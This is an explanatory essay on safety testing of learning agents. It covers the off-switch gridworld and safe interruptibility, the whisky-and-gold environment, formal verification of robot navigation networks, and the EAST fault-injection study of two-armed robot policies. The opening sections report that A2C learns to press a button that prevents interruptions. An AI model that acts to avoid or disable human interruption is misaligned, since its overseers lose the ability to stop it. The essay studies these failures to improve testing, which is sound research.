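A2C and Rainbow behaved differently in the off-switch world because they learn from interruptions differently. The route to the goal passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place for the rest of the episode. To simplify the numbers, suppose an uninterrupted trip earns 40 points and an interrupted one loses 100. Going past the button first adds four steps, which lowers the score to 36 but prevents all interruptions.

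A2C is an on-policy method, so it learns the value of what happens when it follows its policy, including interruptions. It learns to press the button because pressing it earns 36, while ignoring it earns −30 on average.

Q-learning is off-policy, so its targets use the value of the best next action even when an interruption prevents that action. If the interruption replaces the agent's chosen action with another, Q-learning lowers its estimate only for the replacement. Its estimate for the direct route stays at 40, above the 36 for pressing the button, so the agent doesn't press the button.

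In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) call an agent safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted, it eventually learns a policy that would be optimal if the interruptions stopped. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa, a related on-policy algorithm, can easily be made to have it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that Q-learning meets this definition only under certain conditions on exploration, and extends the question to several agents that learn together. That case is harder because each agent is part of the others' environment, so interrupting one changes what the rest experience.

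The proof concerns what an agent learns in the long run, so it doesn't guarantee how a neural network will behave after a million training steps. Rainbow's result also depended on a programming detail. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the action carried out, not the one it had chosen. With the original code, the chosen action would have appeared to fail half the time, making the button look attractive. A tester who compared average returns would have preferred an agent with this error, because pressing the button gives a higher return.

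Q-learning drinks the whisky because of the same property that makes it ignore the off-switch. After drinking, the agent acts at random 90 percent of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Q-learning values that state as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so it counts the whisky's 5 points but not the delay. When Leike and colleagues switched Rainbow to the Sarsa update rule, which uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, the agent learned to avoid the whisky.

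A safety result for one Rainbow agent may not apply to another with different settings. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards of several steps before relying on an estimate of the rest, which makes it partly on-policy. Leike and colleagues turned this feature off because, with three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

### Similar success rates, different guarantees

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) compared three algorithms using formal verification, in which a tester specifies a range of inputs to a network and an output it should never produce. A program called a solver then either finds an input in that range that produces the output or proves that none exists. Such a proof covers the whole range, including inputs that ordinary tests never try.

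Amir and colleagues trained networks with Double DQN, REINFORCE and PPO to steer a small wheeled robot to a target using seven distance sensors. The robot could move forward, turn left or turn right. They kept 260 networks per algorithm, all with a success rate of at least 96 percent during training, and checked six properties of each network. Three concerned driving into an obstacle when the robot could have turned away, and three concerned turning on the spot forever.

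| Result | Double DQN | REINFORCE | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that can drive into an avoidable obstacle | 260 of 260 | 256 of 260 | 236 of 260 |
| Networks that can alternate left and right forever | 260 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 214 of 260 |
| Checks for endless circling that found a violation | 112 of 250 | 125 of 407 | 56 of 452 |
| Networks that passed all six checks | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The success rates barely reflected these differences. PPO did best overall, but REINFORCE was less prone to alternating between left and right.

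The row for endless circling is less certain than it looks, because the solver often reached its 12-hour limit without an answer. Amir and colleagues ran 520 of these checks per algorithm, two for each network, and the solver settled fewer than half of those for Double DQN. Of the settled checks, 45 percent found a violation for Double DQN and 31 percent for REINFORCE. As a share of all 520, the figures are 22 and 24 percent, so the unsettled checks could reverse the order. The solver settled all of the collision checks, so those results don't have this problem.

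A violation proves that at least one bad sensor reading exists, but not how often the robot would meet it, so a network with one tiny weak spot counts the same as one that regularly drives into obstacles. Amir and colleagues therefore describe the PPO networks as more robust in rare cases, not necessarily better overall. However, they confirmed on a physical robot that policies with violations collided or got stuck in loops.

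They also checked whether further training could make a network lose a good property. They trained each algorithm 52 times and took five networks from different points in each run. Across the two circling properties, Double DQN gained a property and later lost it in 21 cases, compared with 10 for REINFORCE and one for PPO. A tester who has verified a DQN should therefore verify it again after further training, even if its success rate hasn't fallen.

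A faster search that follows the network's gradients found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations. Relying on it would have made some networks look safer than they were. But the proofs were feasible partly because the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Even at that size, checking 12 consecutive decisions usually took hours.

### The same distinctions in larger robots

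Some lessons about evaluation apply to other agents because they follow from arithmetic. For example, an agent that passes 100 independent tests may still fail 3 percent of the time, whether it is a DQN or a robot that follows spoken instructions. Other lessons need to be checked on larger agents.

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two policies, ACT and RDT, that control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. RDT also takes written instructions. Both policies learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, and neither uses Q-learning. The researchers introduced faults while the robot worked, for example by hiding an object from the cameras, changing its friction, swapping words in an instruction or delaying an arm.

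For each run, the study recorded separately whether the test was valid, whether the robot met the intended hazard, whether it broke a safety requirement and whether it completed the task. All 1,600 initial runs were valid tests. The robot met the hazard in 1,230 of them and broke a safety requirement in 699. The other 370 runs, in which it did not meet the hazard, were ordinary task failures.

Separating these outcomes reveals a difference between two faults with similar violation rates. Overriding the gripper command led to a violation in 38 percent of runs, and swapping roles in the instruction led to one in 34 percent. The robot met the hazard in 103 of 200 gripper runs and 166 of 200 instruction runs, but once it had, it broke a requirement 74 percent of the time with the gripper fault and 40 percent with the instruction fault. The same distinction applies to a DQN that rarely reaches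 a dangerous state but usually fails once there.

A success rate could also hide unsafe behaviour, as it can in Cart-Pole when the reward omits a requirement. In a later comparison of testing methods, Tian and colleagues ran 515 valid tests with EAST, and in 82 of them the robot completed the task but broke a safety requirement. In one of these, they changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released the container in the wrong position, then completed the original task.

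That example also shows that the results depend heavily on how a violation is defined. The rule counted any release more than 5 centimetres off target horizontally, or 3 centimetres vertically, as unsafe. This would be reasonable for a container of hot oil, but the same error with an empty container is closer to clumsiness than to a safety violation.

The comparison with random testing also resembles the results for small agents, in that wider coverage did not guarantee more failures or more kinds of failure. EAST tried all 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault type in each of five repetitions, while random selection from permitted faults reached 59 to 63. But 35 percent of EAST's valid tests produced a violation, compared with 36 percent for random selection. Random selection also exposed 39 distinct patterns of unsafe behaviour, compared with 27 for EAST.

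EAST does not separate avoidable violations from unavoidable ones. Changing the timing of a handover between the robot's arms caused a violation in all 200 runs. If one arm lets go before the other is ready, perhaps no policy could save the object. Testing a second policy from the same point, as Delta does with its challenger, could help show whether the first was at fault.

### The case for small agents and the case against

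The best argument for small agents is that researchers can use them to identify causes. Leike and colleagues changed Rainbow's update rule but kept the rest of the agent the same, and its response to the whisky changed. Amir and colleagues could compare 780 networks because each took little compute to train and was small enough to verify. Such experiments would be far harder with large robot policies, so it makes sense to study a suspected cause in a small agent first.

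Leike and colleagues also argue that simple worlds can serve as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely there is unlikely to be safe in more complex settings. The argument is persuasive for a fault in the learning rule, such as Q-learning's mistake about the whisky, but weaker when the agent lacks information. Rainbow can't learn from the grid that a stuck box matters, whereas an agent that has learned about the world from text might guess it. Leike and colleagues themselves caution that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove there is none.

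The best argument against using small agents as test subjects is that their tasks leave out whole classes of hazard. To decide which faults to introduce, Tian and colleagues collected 81 pieces of evidence about safety failures from 15 papers on robots and related systems. Only 13 concerned unsafe contact or collisions, which roughly correspond to the cart running off its track in Cart-Pole. Another 38 concerned dangerous contexts, such as a robot obeying a harmful instruction. A Cart-Pole agent never receives an instruction, so neither more episodes nor a better search method can reveal that failure. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so they don't show how common each hazard is in practice.
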